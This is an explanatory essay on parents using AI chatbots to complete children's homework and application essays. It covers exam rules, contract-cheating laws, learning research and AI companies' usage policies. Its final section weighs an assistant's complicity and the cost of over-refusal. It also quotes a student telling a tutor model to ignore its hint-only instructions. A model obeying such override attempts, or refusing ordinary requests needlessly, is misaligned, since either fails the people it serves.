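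But a school can suspect that parents do the work without agreeing to it. The maths teachers in QCA's review had to confirm who had done a pupil's coursework, so one of their complaints was that parents or older siblings could easily complete it. Vague rules are a good excuse for a parent who suggested a structure for an essay without realising that this went too far, but a poor one for a parent who supplied all 1,000 words.

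Teenagers make a similar argument. In an article from the education news site The 74, carried by Boston 25 News, Denise Pope, a Stanford researcher who studies cheating, said many students see consulting AI as no different from asking a parent or calling a tutor. They're right that the source of an explanation doesn't matter much. But by the same reasoning, an essay written by a parent misleads the teacher just as much as one written by AI.

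A more cynical objection is that these essays were never honest. Isley and colleagues accept that applicants often relied on mentors and teachers before chatbots, and Hagemann mentions editing services, friends and family. Some essays were invented. FOX6 News' *Mom gets 5 weeks in prison for son's online class cheating* describes one from the US college admissions scandal, in which more than 50 people were charged. Prosecutors said David Sidoo, a former professional football player, and a consultant made up a story for his son's essay in which Los Angeles gang members held the boy at gunpoint until a rival gang member called Nugget saved him.

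Readers can learn from an imperfect signal. In the example of 100 essays, weak writers wrote a fifth of the good essays even when everyone was honest, yet a good essay was still worth reading. Readers can allow for advice if they expect most applicants to have had some, but they can't allow for Nugget without knowing about him.

The cynical objection that admissions readers no longer believe essays also conflicts with the parent's own plan, since a parent who substitutes an essay is counting on readers to trust it. Readers trust essays largely because other applicants have told the truth.

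The last objection is that universities use AI to read the essays. In January 2025 the student newspaper at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) reported that the university was using AI to evaluate the grammar and writing style of applicants' essays. Applicants, parents and students protested. According to Gecker, UNC then updated its admissions website. The site says that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and transcripts and that trained people evaluate every application comprehensively. *AI Is Taking Over College Admissions* (Zahra, 2024) quotes a high school student in Texas who thought it would be hypocritical for colleges to use AI while forbidding applicants to.

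A college that scores essays with software is not being hypocritical when it objects to essays written by chatbots, because scoring an essay and writing one are different tasks. A teacher may mark sums with a calculator that pupils aren't allowed to use, because the sums are meant to test the pupils. Similarly, an admissions essay is meant to tell the reader about the applicant, so an essay written by a chatbot misleads the reader. Scoring by software misleads the applicant only if the college has told her, or let her assume, that people do all the scoring.

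Gecker reports experts saying that colleges are in some cases quietly adding AI to their evaluations. Applicants to a college that does this have a fair complaint, and can reasonably ask for an explanation or a human reading. Virginia Tech has been more open about its use of AI, which has replaced one of the two people who used to score each of its four short essays. If the AI and human scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay.

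UNC can also be criticized for scoring grammar and style. These improved the most in the master's applications after ChatGPT was released, so the scores measure what a chatbot supplies most easily. Applicants who wrote their own essays have the best reason to object.

### What schools and colleges have changed

England replaced some GCSE coursework before chatbots existed, partly to keep parents from doing the work. QCA's 2006 review noted that pupils typically did coursework without close supervision, and called the authenticity of their work a major issue on which there was little research in schools. QCA then replaced coursework in subjects such as history, geography and English literature with "controlled assessments". CYP Now's *Moves to prevent GCSE cheating* says pupils complete these at school under strict supervision and within time limits. Ofqual's *Review of Controlled Assessment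 in GCSEs* (2013) dates the change to 2009.

It isn't clear how much parents' work had distorted results. In the early 1990s about two-thirds of 16-year-olds took GCSE English courses assessed entirely by coursework. When coursework was limited to 40%, many people expected results to suffer, but the share of pupils with grades A* to C rose from 57.0% in 1993 to 58.4% in 1994. A fall would have been more likely if parents had been raising national results much. But exam boards decide what mark earns each grade, so a steady share of good grades can't show whether the right pupils got them.

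Supervision has a drawback for pupils who would have done their own work. Coursework gave pupils time to follow a question further than a timed exam allows, and nearly all the history teachers in QCA's 2005 survey thought it was an important part of the course.

AI has put the future of the remaining coursework in doubt. Booth (2026), in *Scrapping essays over AI fears 'never off the table', says Ofqual boss*, reports that Conservative governments cut most coursework, but extended essays still count for 20% of history and English A levels. In March 2026 Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, wrote to exam boards telling them to check more rigorously whose work pupils were submitting. A month later he told Booth that scrapping such essays might be right in some cases. He also suggested keeping them and adding "checkpoints", at which teachers would go over the work with pupils and sign it off as authentic.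 A parent could still supply ideas between checkpoints, but couldn't easily produce a whole essay unnoticed. Dyson, in *More scrutiny of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reports that Bauckham later promised "far, far more scrutiny" for written coursework in reformed qualifications.

In 2025, students lost an entire GCSE or A level for malpractice in 1,125 cases, and lost marks in nearly 2,000. Those figures cover every sort of malpractice, including taking phones into exams, and Bauckham says that boards detect relatively few cases involving AI. Ofqual's briefing pack suggests that schools ask parents to make sure their children know they must complete their own coursework, but it does not address parents who are thinking of completing it themselves.

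In the United States, some teachers have cut back on homework or dropped it. The 74 interviewed several for the same article, though nobody seems to have counted how many have done this nationally. Al Rabanera, who teaches maths in California, no longer sends home problems that students can paste into a chatbot, and has replaced rote exercises with posters and design challenges in class. Ashley Kannan, who teaches history in Illinois, still sets a paragraph about a historical figure but now talks through it with each student. Pope advises teachers to start homework in class, where they can see after ten minutes who has finished and who is stuck. Families might welcome this too, since a worksheet finished at school doesn't have to be done at home late in the evening.

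The teachers' suspicions have some support. A study led by Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, analysed 3.2 million maths problems that students had worked on over a decade on ALEKS, an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, high school students spent 31% less time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, compared with problems that required them to work with a graph on the screen. The difference disappeared when students took supervised tests without AI. Time on the platform can't show whether a student or a parent used the chatbot, but this makes little difference to a teacher trying to find out which students understand the maths.

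Colleges have mostly kept the essay but trust it less. Duke still asks for essays but stopped giving them a numerical rating in 2024. Zahra quotes Christoph Guttentag, Duke's dean of undergraduate admissions, as saying that readers instead consider essays "holistically" when they think about a candidate. This limits what a family can gain from a polished fake, but also what a gifted writer can gain from her own essay, which is the loss to strong writers in the example of 100 essays.

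Other universities have added checks or rebuilt their admissions process. Caltech introduced video interviews about research projects, and Virginia Tech introduced an AI reader, both starting with applicants for 2026 entry. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied overhauled its admissions for the latest round after seeing their early results.

### Parents and the law on contract cheating

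A parent who writes a child's essay without being paid usually breaks a school or college rule but not the law. Australia nearly criminalised this for some parents.

In 2019 Australia's government drafted a law against contract cheating, in which someone else completes a student's assignment, typically for a fee. The draft covered anyone who provided "any part of a piece of work" that a student had to complete. Universities Australia, which represents the country's universities, warned that this could include relatives who proofread an essay and suggested extra text. The New Daily's *University cheating crackdown could result in fines for helpful friends and family* (2019) reported maximum penalties of two years in prison or a A$210,000 fine.

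The government narrowed the bill that became the Parliament of Australia's *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Amendment (Prohibiting Academic Cheating Services) Act* (2020). Under the Act, providing a cheating service is a crime only if it is done for a commercial purpose. The work must also make up all or a substantial part of an assessment that students have to do personally, or be work that someone could reasonably regard that way. This should mean the offence does not apply to proofreaders. But a separate provision sets a civil penalty, a fine without a criminal conviction, and doesn't require a commercial purpose. A Parliament of Australia briefing on the bill concluded that friends and family who did a student's work would be liable for this penalty.

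Tracey Bretag, an Australian expert on academic integrity, wanted the law to cover unpaid helpers as well as businesses. Her research found that domestic students who got others to do their work mostly turned to people they knew, including parents. International students were more likely to pay a professional, partly because they had no such network nearby. Bretag argued that a law that applied only to businesses would let domestic students and their families cheat without consequence.

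The Australian Greens' *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Amendment (Prohibiting Academic Cheating Services) Bill* (2020), a speech in the Senate, argued instead that a penalty of more than A$110,000 was wildly out of proportion for a relative and that universities were better placed to deal with such cases. The party proposed limiting the civil penalty to commercial providers, but the final Act doesn't include that change. Bretag is right that an unpaid parent misleads a university as much as a paid stranger does, but the Greens have the better argument about punishment, since a business can corrupt thousands of results and a parent seldom corrupts more than a few.

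The UK Parliament's *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* makes it an offence in England, punishable by a fine, to complete a student's assignment or arrange for someone else to do so "in commercial circumstances", meaning in the course of business. It therefore doesn't apply to unpaid parents. The offence covers work for students in sixth forms, colleges and universities, and for others past compulsory school age who are entered for exams.

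The table sets out how the two Acts appear to apply.

| Who does the work | Australia | England |
|---|---|---|
| A business, for a university student | Crime, with up to two years in prison | Crime, with a fine |
| A business, for a 17-year-old's school coursework | Not covered | Crime, with a fine |
| An unpaid parent, for a university student | Civil penalty | Not covered |
| An unpaid parent, for a 15-year-old's history essay | Not covered | Not covered |
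| An unpaid parent, for a university application essay | Not covered | Not covered |

Application essays fall outside both Acts because they aren't part of a course or qualification. Under the English Act, students don't commit an offence merely by using a cheating service, even if doing so encourages or assists the business that runs it. This exemption covers only students, so a parent who hired an essay-writing firm for a sixth-former couldn't rely on it.

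Enforcement would be difficult in any case. The Australian briefing describes a study of Twitter in which three-quarters of the people openly offering to write assignments said they were in US states that ban the trade. Parents would be even harder to detect because they don't advertise.

Prosecutors can also use general fraud law, as they did against Karen Littlefair of California, whose son was on academic probation at Georgetown University. She paid about $9,000 to the company of Rick Singer, the consultant at the centre of the admissions scandal, and one of its employees took four online classes in her son's name. When one class ended in a C, Littlefair wrote that she had expected a discount. Her son used the credits to graduate in 2018.

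She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications to defraud someone. The judge sentenced her to five weeks in prison, two years of supervised release with 300 hours of community service, and a $209,000 fine, according to *California Woman Sentenced in College Admissions Case* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2020).

Littlefair had paid a business to earn university credits for her son over several courses, so her conviction doesn't mean that prosecutors would pursue a parent over one essay from a free chatbot. Such a parent might recognise her defence, however. Bloomberg's *Ex-Treasury Staffer's Mom Gets Jail for Cheating to Graduate Him* (2020) reports that she told the court she had "acted out of love" but had ended up hurting her son greatly. The judge told her that by involving him she had taught him it was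 OK to cheat. Prosecutors charged none of the students in the scandal, but her lawyer said the son had lost his job at the US Treasury and his Georgetown degree.

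## Harm to the child

When parents do a child's work, the child misses practice, may become less confident and independent, risks punishment, and may learn from the parents that deceiving people is acceptable. Researchers have studied the effects of missed practice closely, but have hardly studied whether children learn to accept deception.

### Missed practice

A child misses out on practice only if the task would have taught them something and they would otherwise have done it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best experiment on what students lose by using a chatbot in that case. They gave nearly 1,000 maths students at a large high school in Turkey different kinds of help and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which was published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025.

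*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. Each class had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher went over a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their textbook and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor version, which had been given the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The table gives the researchers' estimates of the average scores, out of 100.

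| Practised with | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on the exam, which students took without it, those who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127%, but its users' exam scores were not clearly different from those of students who had learned from a textbook.

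The students' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" It was right only 51% of the time, but the researchers found no clear sign that its faulty reasoning explained the lower exam scores. They think students used it as a "crutch" instead of solving the problems themselves. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, which gives students even less reason to think about the answer.

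The students who had used the plain chatbot didn't believe they had learned any less. Parents might not have noticed either. When Bursztyn and colleagues offered parents a bonus for accurately guessing the result of this experiment, they expected, on average, that the chatbot had improved students' scores.

A smaller university experiment found no clear drop in exam scores. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) gave 153 undergraduates on a maths course a chatbot and a tool that commented on their homework, and randomly chose who got them first. While only the early group had access, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework and not significantly differently on exams. Once everyone had access, students scored about three points lower on the next exam for every extra 100 messages they had sent the chatbot, but this may be because those who found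 the course hardest sent the most messages.

Both experiments were short, but *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county, along with a survey of when each student started using AI. Before they started, students who took up AI had almost the same scores as students who never did. About six months after starting, their homework scores were 18% higher, they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, and their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The drop in exam scores was mainly among the four-fifths of users who finished their homework unusually fast with high marks, presumably because AI was doing it. Users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little.

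That fall in exam scores is enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom tenth. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so something else may have caused some of the fall. For example, a boy who loses interest in school might start copying his homework and stop revising in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI had a fall that large over six months. It is still easier to believe that using AI lowers scores than that it lowers them this much.

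Data from the ALEKS maths platform support the same conclusion. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found that students' time on word problems fell by 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school, but did not detectably change in Grade 5, when children are about ten. The study also examined supervised tests that colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Over nearly three years, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60% of the word problems right, that would mean about 53%. On unsupervised versions, the odds rose by 85%, most likely because students could ask AI.

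The researchers couldn't see who had used AI, and they measured study time in different students from those who took these tests, so they can't show that a particular student practised less and then forgot more. The estimate is also rough, as the odds could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why students would do worse on word problems under supervision and better without it.

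### Why a parent's substitution may cost more, or less

In all of these studies, students used AI themselves. A student who types a word problem into a chatbot has seen the problem and may read the solution. The seven-year-old with the frog worksheet is asleep and may never look at the worksheet again. The ALEKS figures also suggest that young children seldom choose to use AI for their maths, so a parent may be the only person who could make them miss practice this way.

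Young children are learning most skills for the first time. Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026), in *Open Problem*, distinguish skills that weaken when people rely on technology from skills they never acquire. A parent who lets a chatbot write every work email may get rusty and can brush up later, but a child who never learned to subtract would have to learn it from scratch.

The child may miss out on help as well as practice. A teacher who gets back twelve correct subtraction problems has no reason to explain borrowing again. Rismanchian and colleagues worry about the same problem in software such as ALEKS, which may credit students with mastering material when a chatbot supplied the answers.

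A parent's substitution could also do less harm because it may be rare. If a child gets four worksheets a week for 36 weeks, a parent who finishes one of them removes less than 1% of the year's practice, and the child will do subtraction again the next day. In the Chinese study, the loss grew with use, from about 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Even the lightest of these users used it week after week, so a parent doing the work on a single evening should matter much less.

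Students get long assignments less often than short ones. A fifteen-year-old may write only four long history essays in a year, and a parent who supplies one removes a quarter of that practice. Most applicants write a main application essay only once.

### Research on parents' homework help

Much of the help parents give with homework seems to make little difference to achievement. Katerina Bodovski and colleagues found no significant link between the two in elementary school, according to Penn State's *Study finds parental help with homework has no impact on student achievement*. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Parental Homework Involvement and Students' Achievement*, combined 28 studies and found that children whose parents were more involved tended to do very slightly worse (a correlation of −0.064).

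The kind of help matters more than the amount. Children did better when parents supported their independence, for instance by encouraging their own ideas about how to tackle a task (+0.164). They did worse when parents helped directly with the content (−0.151) or monitored and controlled the work (−0.152). Xu and colleagues describe these last two kinds of help as largely unrelated to achievement, but both figures should be treated with caution because they fall outside their printed uncertainty ranges.

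*Parental homework involvement and students' mathematics achievement* (2023), a meta-analysis of 20 studies, found a similar split. Supportive help had a small positive correlation with maths achievement (0.076), and intrusive help had a negative one (−0.153), which was strongest in high school. Intrusive help includes solving homework that the child hasn't asked for help with, which is the closest these studies come to measuring substitution. But it also includes scolding and insisting on the parent's own method, and neither meta-analysis separates out the parents who did the work.

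The negative correlations also do not show that help does harm, because struggling children get more of it. If a ten-year-old falls behind in fractions, her father may start helping every night. By spring she may have improved a good deal and still be behind classmates who never needed help. A survey taken then would link help with low marks, even though the help had worked.

Silinskas, Niemi and colleagues (2013) tested 2,261 children three times during their first two grades and found that poor performance prompted parents to help with homework (*Children's poor academic performance evokes parental homework assistance*). *Sociologist upends notions about parental help with homework* (2018) describes another study, in which parents were less likely to help every day if their child had high scores. Li, one of the researchers on that study, said the struggling children "actually improved"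 when they got help.

Controlling for children's earlier results reduces the problem. Moroni and colleagues did this in *The Need to Distinguish Between Quantity and Quality*, a study of 1,685 eighth-graders. Help that students experienced as supportive still predicted progress, and help they experienced as intrusive predicted the opposite, but both effects would have looked larger without this control. Surveys of parents about AI substitution will have the same problem, because children who can do the work seldom need someone else to do it for them.

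### Confidence and independence

Doing a child's work for them damages the child's confidence if the child takes it as a judgement on their ability. A fifteen-year-old whose father replaces her essay with a better one may reasonably conclude that he thinks she can't write. The maths meta-analysis cites research in which parents who stepped in uninvited left students feeling less competent. It also warns that direct help can have this effect even when children ask for it, and that parents may find it hard to stop helping once the child no longer needs it.

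Children can also come to overestimate their ability. In the Turkish experiment, students with the tutor version thought it had significantly improved their exam performance, but it hadn't. A girl who gets high marks for essays that a chatbot wrote may choose history for her A levels because she believes she is good at it.

Independence also includes planning the work and admitting when it isn't finished. A twelve-year-old who forgets an assignment and has to tell the teacher usually gets a mild telling-off and remembers next time. If a parent produces the assignment at eleven at night, the child may not learn to do these things until the consequences are worse. The Conversation's *Should parents help their kids with homework?* cites researchers' advice that parents offer hints, not complete assignments themselves, and probably phase out direct help by high school.

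In one US survey of 2,818 mothers that Hallitschke and colleagues cite, 62% said AI made it harder for their children to learn problem-solving and independent thinking. These are mothers' opinions, and no one seems to have measured the confidence of children whose parents use AI to do the children's work. The evidence on intrusive help makes harm to confidence plausible, particularly for teenagers, but doesn't show how large it is.

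### Punishment

A child can be punished if someone discovers or suspects that a parent used AI to do the work. Few teachers would punish a seven-year-old over a worksheet, but exam boards can cancel a teenager's qualification and colleges can withdraw an offer. Nobody knows how often such work leads to a penalty, because undetected cases leave no record.

The child's name is on the work, so the child is penalized and is poorly placed to answer an accusation. If a teacher asks a boy why his essay on the First World War puts the alliances before the assassination, he has to bluff or say that his father had AI write it. A parent who accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of a cancelled GCSE is imposing that risk on the child. Hiding the AI's part more carefully may make detection less likely, but the child still misses the practice and the deception becomes more elaborate.

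### Learning to deceive

When a parent uses AI to do a child's work, the child can learn dishonesty from it only if they know about it and understand that it misleads someone. A teenager will understand this at once, but a seven-year-old who finds her worksheet completed overnight may think nothing of it unless a parent tells her to keep quiet.

There is little evidence for this harm. The coin-toss experiment in Chicago Heights suggested that parents worry about setting a bad example, but the researchers didn't test what the children learned. Many teenagers also cheat without help from their parents. Boston 25 News reports that Denise Pope's group studied nearly 30,000 high school students and found that about a third had copied someone's homework in the past month. A careful study would be needed to isolate how much a parent's example adds to such cheating.

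Parents still have reason to take the risk seriously, because they rely on their own example to teach their children to be honest with them. A father who catches his son lying has a weaker case for honesty if the two of them have misled a teacher about the son's schoolwork.

### Worthless homework, too much homework and one-off rescues

Some homework teaches nothing, so a child who doesn't do it misses no useful practice. A girl who can already subtract gains little from another twelve subtractions, and colouring in a castle may teach no history. Justin Reich of MIT, who has spent years studying why students cheat, says they typically explain that the assignment didn't seem worth their time. Others say they ran out of time, felt under pressure, or got stuck with no one to ask. Pope advises schools to check whether their homework makes students think.

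It is hard to know which homework is worthless. Practice tends to look pointless to anyone who mastered the skill long ago, as parents have with subtraction. Students can also misjudge their own learning, as the Turkish students did. A parent can find out by asking the child to do two of the twelve subtractions alone. If she gets them right easily, the other ten probably don't matter much. If she can't do them, she still needs to learn the skill, and a worksheet completed for her would hide that from her teacher.

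Useful homework can still be too much. Students in the Chinese study who didn't use AI spent about an hour on each weekly assignment in seven to nine subjects, or between seven and ten hours in total, mostly at the weekend. A parent could reasonably want some of that time back for sleep or friends. But the students who cut their homework time by using AI did much worse in exams, which suggests that the work was teaching them something. Parents who decide that rest is worth more than the practice can usually stop the work after an hour and tell the teacher. Using AI to complete the work is easier to defend where the school punishes children when their parents send honest notes.

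Illness is a good reason to ask for an extension. A boy with a fever would learn little from writing an essay that evening, but he could get the practice a week later. If a chatbot writes the essay instead, he loses that practice because his teacher believes he has already done the work.

A parent who once finishes a page for a child in tears has probably done no measurable harm to the child's learning, and may have spared the family a miserable night. But a child who couldn't do Monday's work often finds Thursday's harder, because it builds on Monday's, and needs help again. Strömberg and colleagues found that exam losses grew over months, and they suggest that students who skip homework may also learn less from later material.

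### Children who ask, object or never find out

A fifteen-year-old whose father uses AI to write her history essay still misses the practice, even if she begged him to do it, and she may not be able to judge what she is giving up. Parents regularly refuse children what they want now for the sake of what they will need later, as when they insist on a visit to the dentist, so her request is a weak defence for him. A seventeen-year-old has a stronger claim to make her own mistakes. That may be a reason for her parents not to stop her from using AI herself, but it doesn't oblige them to use it for her. She also can't consent on behalf of her teacher, who is misled about who did the work.

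A seven-year-old's consent means less than an older child's, but young children still have views about their work. Some would be glad to find a worksheet finished, while others would be upset that someone else had written about something they cared about.

The harm is worse when a teenager wants to write her own essay and her parents insist on replacing it. This is a strong form of intrusive help, at the age when the maths meta-analysis found the strongest negative link with achievement. She also has to choose between signing a false declaration and defying the people who may be paying for college. Parents overrule teenagers about parties and bedtimes to protect them, but here they would be using the same authority to make her lie. If they think her essay is bad, they can tell her so and let her decide what to change.

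A daughter who doesn't know that her parents used AI on her admissions essay can't object, and she gets a false picture of herself. If a college praises the essay, she will think it is praising her writing, and she may choose courses on that basis. If she finds out in her second year, she may start to wonder which of her other successes her parents arranged.

### Someone else's account of her life

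When a parent uses AI to write an application essay, the child can lose the chance to be described accurately, as well as practice in writing. The mother who described the garage to a chatbot never heard that her daughter had stayed to see whether she could finish the engine. The chatbot might write instead that she had learned perseverance, or had wanted to make her grandfather proud, which would make her seem more conventional to the admissions reader than she is.

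The girl would miss a chance to work out what the summer meant to her. People often don't know what they think of an experience until they try to describe it, and crossing out a sentence because it isn't quite true is part of finding out. Strömberg and colleagues cite a little evidence that chatbots weaken people's grasp of what they write. In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had more trouble recalling their own arguments. Those essays weren't about the writers' own lives, so the claim about the girl rests mainly on argument.

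A child whose parent uses AI to write her admissions essay also loses some control over how strangers see her. Most of a college application is other people's judgements of her, such as grades and teachers' letters, and the essay is often the main place where she can describe herself. A parent may disclose something she would have kept private, such as an eating disorder or a divorce, because it can make a powerful essay. She might have chosen to write about an interest instead, such as engines.

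Parents can answer that the application essay is already an artificial exercise. Teenagers know that colleges like stories about obstacles, and many write what they think the reader wants. A boy who would have written three insincere paragraphs loses little self-knowledge if a chatbot writes them instead. Parents can also point out that families tell each other's stories all the time, and that children get much of their sense of who they are from these stories. But a daughter can correct her mother at dinner, whereas once her mother's version has gone to a college under the daughter's name, she may have to defend it in an interview as her own memory.

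## What the assistant is responsible for, and what AI companies' rules say

An assistant that writes a child's essay does most of the work in what may turn out to be a deception. A person who did the same might be complicit, meaning that they share responsibility for someone else's wrong because they knowingly contributed to it. Applied to the assistant, the argument runs:

1. A parent does wrong by getting an essay for a child to hand in as their own.
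2. An assistant that writes the essay contributes to this wrong.
3. The assistant has enough information to foresee it.
4. Nothing justifies the contribution.
5. So the assistant should not write the essay.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be responsible for anything, but the people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google who choose how to train their models certainly can be. Anyone who thinks it makes no sense to blame a chatbot can read the argument as being about what its maker should train it to do.

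How much blame the assistant deserves depends on how wrong the parent's act is, and the case against the parent is strongest for the application essay and weakest for the frog worksheet. A parent who uses a chatbot to finish the last page because the school punishes honest notes may do nothing wrong, and then the assistant would not be complicit in anything. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a helper's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributed, what they knew and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. An assistant could therefore write the entire frog worksheet and bear very little blame, because any wrong involved is minor.

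### How much the assistant contributes

The assistant may write the whole essay, but the parent and child decide what to do with it. A boy could read a 1,000-word essay on the First World War to see what a good answer looks like before he writes his own, and he deceives nobody unless he hands it in as his own work.

Someone else's free choice reduces a helper's responsibility without always removing it. A man who lends his car to a friend isn't to blame if the friend unexpectedly uses it to rob a shop. But if the friend announced the robbery when asking for the keys, the man shares the blame, even though the friend chose to commit it. The assistant's responsibility therefore depends a good deal on what the parent has told it.

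Some requests also have no plausible innocent use. An assistant that writes a child's essay and misplaces apostrophes at the parent's request is helping to hide who wrote it.

Parents can reply that refusing is pointless, because another chatbot would write the essay anyway. Bernard Williams described a similar case. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

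The excuse is also weak because several companies can use it. OpenAI can say that Claude or Gemini would have written the essay, and Anthropic and Google can say the same about ChatGPT. If the excuse cleared all of them, no company would be responsible for an essay that one of their models wrote.

The availability of other tools affects how much good a refusal would do. Some parents will open a different chatbot within a minute. Others will spend an evening writing the essay themselves, without AI, or give up.

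### What the assistant can tell from a request

When a parent types "write 1,000 words on the causes of the First World War", the assistant doesn't know that a parent is asking, how old the child is, what the teacher allows, or whether anyone will hand the essay in. It could ask, but it couldn't check the answer. If the parent lies, the assistant is much like the daughter who signed a false declaration without knowing that her mother had replaced her essay. The assistant helps mislead the college, but most of the blame belongs to the parent.

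Parents who want a convincing imitation of their child's writing usually have to tell the assistant more. The Common Application publishes its essay prompts and its fraud policy, so when a parent asks for an answer to one of those prompts in a daughter's voice, there is little doubt that the essay is for a college application and that the rules forbid it.

When a company changes how its model responds to a request, it in effect sets a general rule for everyone who sends a similar one, whereas a human tutor who bends a rule for one family affects one essay. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which response would be best overall.

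Suppose 1,000 parents send each of the requests below, and four in five of those who plan to hand in the essay will get one elsewhere if the assistant refuses. These numbers are invented to show why the wording of a request matters.

| Request | Parents who plan to hand it in | Parents with another purpose | Substitutions that refusing prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay on the causes of the war | 300 | 700 | 60 |
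| An essay that meets the marking criteria on an attached assignment sheet | 700 | 300 | 140 |
| An essay in the son's style, with his usual mistakes | 980 | 20 | 196 |

If the assistant refused the plain request, it would turn away nearly 12 parents with an innocent purpose for each substitution it prevented. If it refused the request to include the son's usual mistakes, it would turn away only about one innocent parent for every ten substitutions it prevented. The innocent parents could go elsewhere too, so they might lose only a little time, but a chatbot that often turned people away needlessly would be a poor and insulting product.

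A parent can argue that one substituted essay harms each rival applicant too little to notice, but a company couldn't use that excuse if its assistant had written thousands of them.

### Whether the assistant can act on a parent's love

Parents have a reason to favour their own child that other people don't have. The assistant has no child, but it can act on a parent's behalf, as a babysitter does. If two children start crying in a playground, the babysitter goes first to the one in her care, because that child's mother asked her to look after him. An assistant can likewise coach one girl on her application essay without checking whether other applicants have help.

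The babysitter may not do anything on the mother's behalf that the mother may not do herself, such as pushing other children off the swing to give her son a turn. Parents may favour their child, but deceiving an admissions reader would cross a side constraint, so they can't give an assistant permission to do it.

A parent's love might still partly excuse a bad decision. A father who is exhausted and frightened about his son's future deserves some sympathy if he makes one late at night. That excuse doesn't apply to the company that trained the model, which made its decision months earlier and under no such pressure.

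An assistant may also be helping the parents of competing applicants. If it writes all the applicants' essays, the advantages cancel out and the college learns less about every applicant, whereas coaching them all can help each child write a better essay.

### Word processors, lawyers, ghostwriters and tutors

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public guide to how its models should behave, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" for giving people more control over what they do. This view is important because adults shouldn't have to justify every document to their software. People don't generally blame the maker of a word processor when a parent uses it to type a child's essay, but an assistant can supply the essay's argument as well as record it. It can also respond differently when the parent types that the teacher mustn't find out.

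A lawyer may put a client's interests ahead of a stranger's without deciding who deserves to win. This supports an assistant that takes the parent's side in most things. But courts can let lawyers be partisan because the other side usually has a lawyer too and a judge hears both, whereas nobody represents the other applicants when a parent talks to a chatbot. Even for lawyers, the American Bar Association's model rules forbid helping a client with conduct they know is fraudulent or offering a court evidence they know is false. Lawyers do draft statements for clients to sign, but the judge knows this and isn't grading the client's writing.

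The assistant's role is closest to a ghostwriter's, because it produces a complete text for someone else to put their name to. Much ghostwriting is harmless because readers expect it. Most people who hear a president's speech don't assume the president wrote it alone, and they mainly want to know what the president is committed to. But an examiner wants to know whether the pupil can write the essay, so a ghostwriter who supplies it defeats the purpose.

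A good tutor is a useful example for an assistant helping a child to learn, because a good tutor can help a great deal without taking over. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has set up OpenAI's model as a maths tutor for a ninth-grader and told it to offer hints. If the student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, OpenAI says the model should keep giving hints. The tutor version in the Turkish experiment worked in much the same way.

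But most parents aren't using the assistant as a tutor. A father may want the full solution so that he can explain it to his daughter, and making him work through hints first would be silly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version designed for learning, which takes on some of the tutor's role. The company automatically gives this version to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. A parent who asks for an essay from an adult account would normally bypass it, even though a teenager will hand the essay in.

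OpenAI asks its model to behave like a conscientious employee, who pushes back politely on some requests but respects the user's final decisions. Suppose a manager asks his secretary to write his daughter's college essay. She might offer to read the girl's draft instead. She can refuse without calling the college, searching his desk for other misconduct or lecturing him about honesty. If she writes the essay because she fears losing her job, she has an excuse that the AI assistant lacks.

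### What users agree to

AI companies publish terms for the people who use their products, and separate guidance on how their models should respond. A parent can therefore break a company's terms with an essay that the company's model wrote when asked.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are a contract between the company and individual ChatGPT users, with a separate version for people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Users must also follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, which prohibit using its services for "academic dishonesty". The ban doesn't seem to be new, since OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) doesn't list it among the changes.

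OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty doesn't define the term or mention parents, but it concerns what people use the service for, so it covers a parent who orders a graded history essay just as it covers a student who does. An ungraded worksheet is harder to classify. An application essay isn't schoolwork, but OpenAI also bans using its services for "deceit", which would cover it. Both bans appear in a section against using its tools to deceive people or interfere with their ability to get an education. A parent who substitutes an AI-written essay for the child's own can do both, although interfering with the child's education is rarely the aim.

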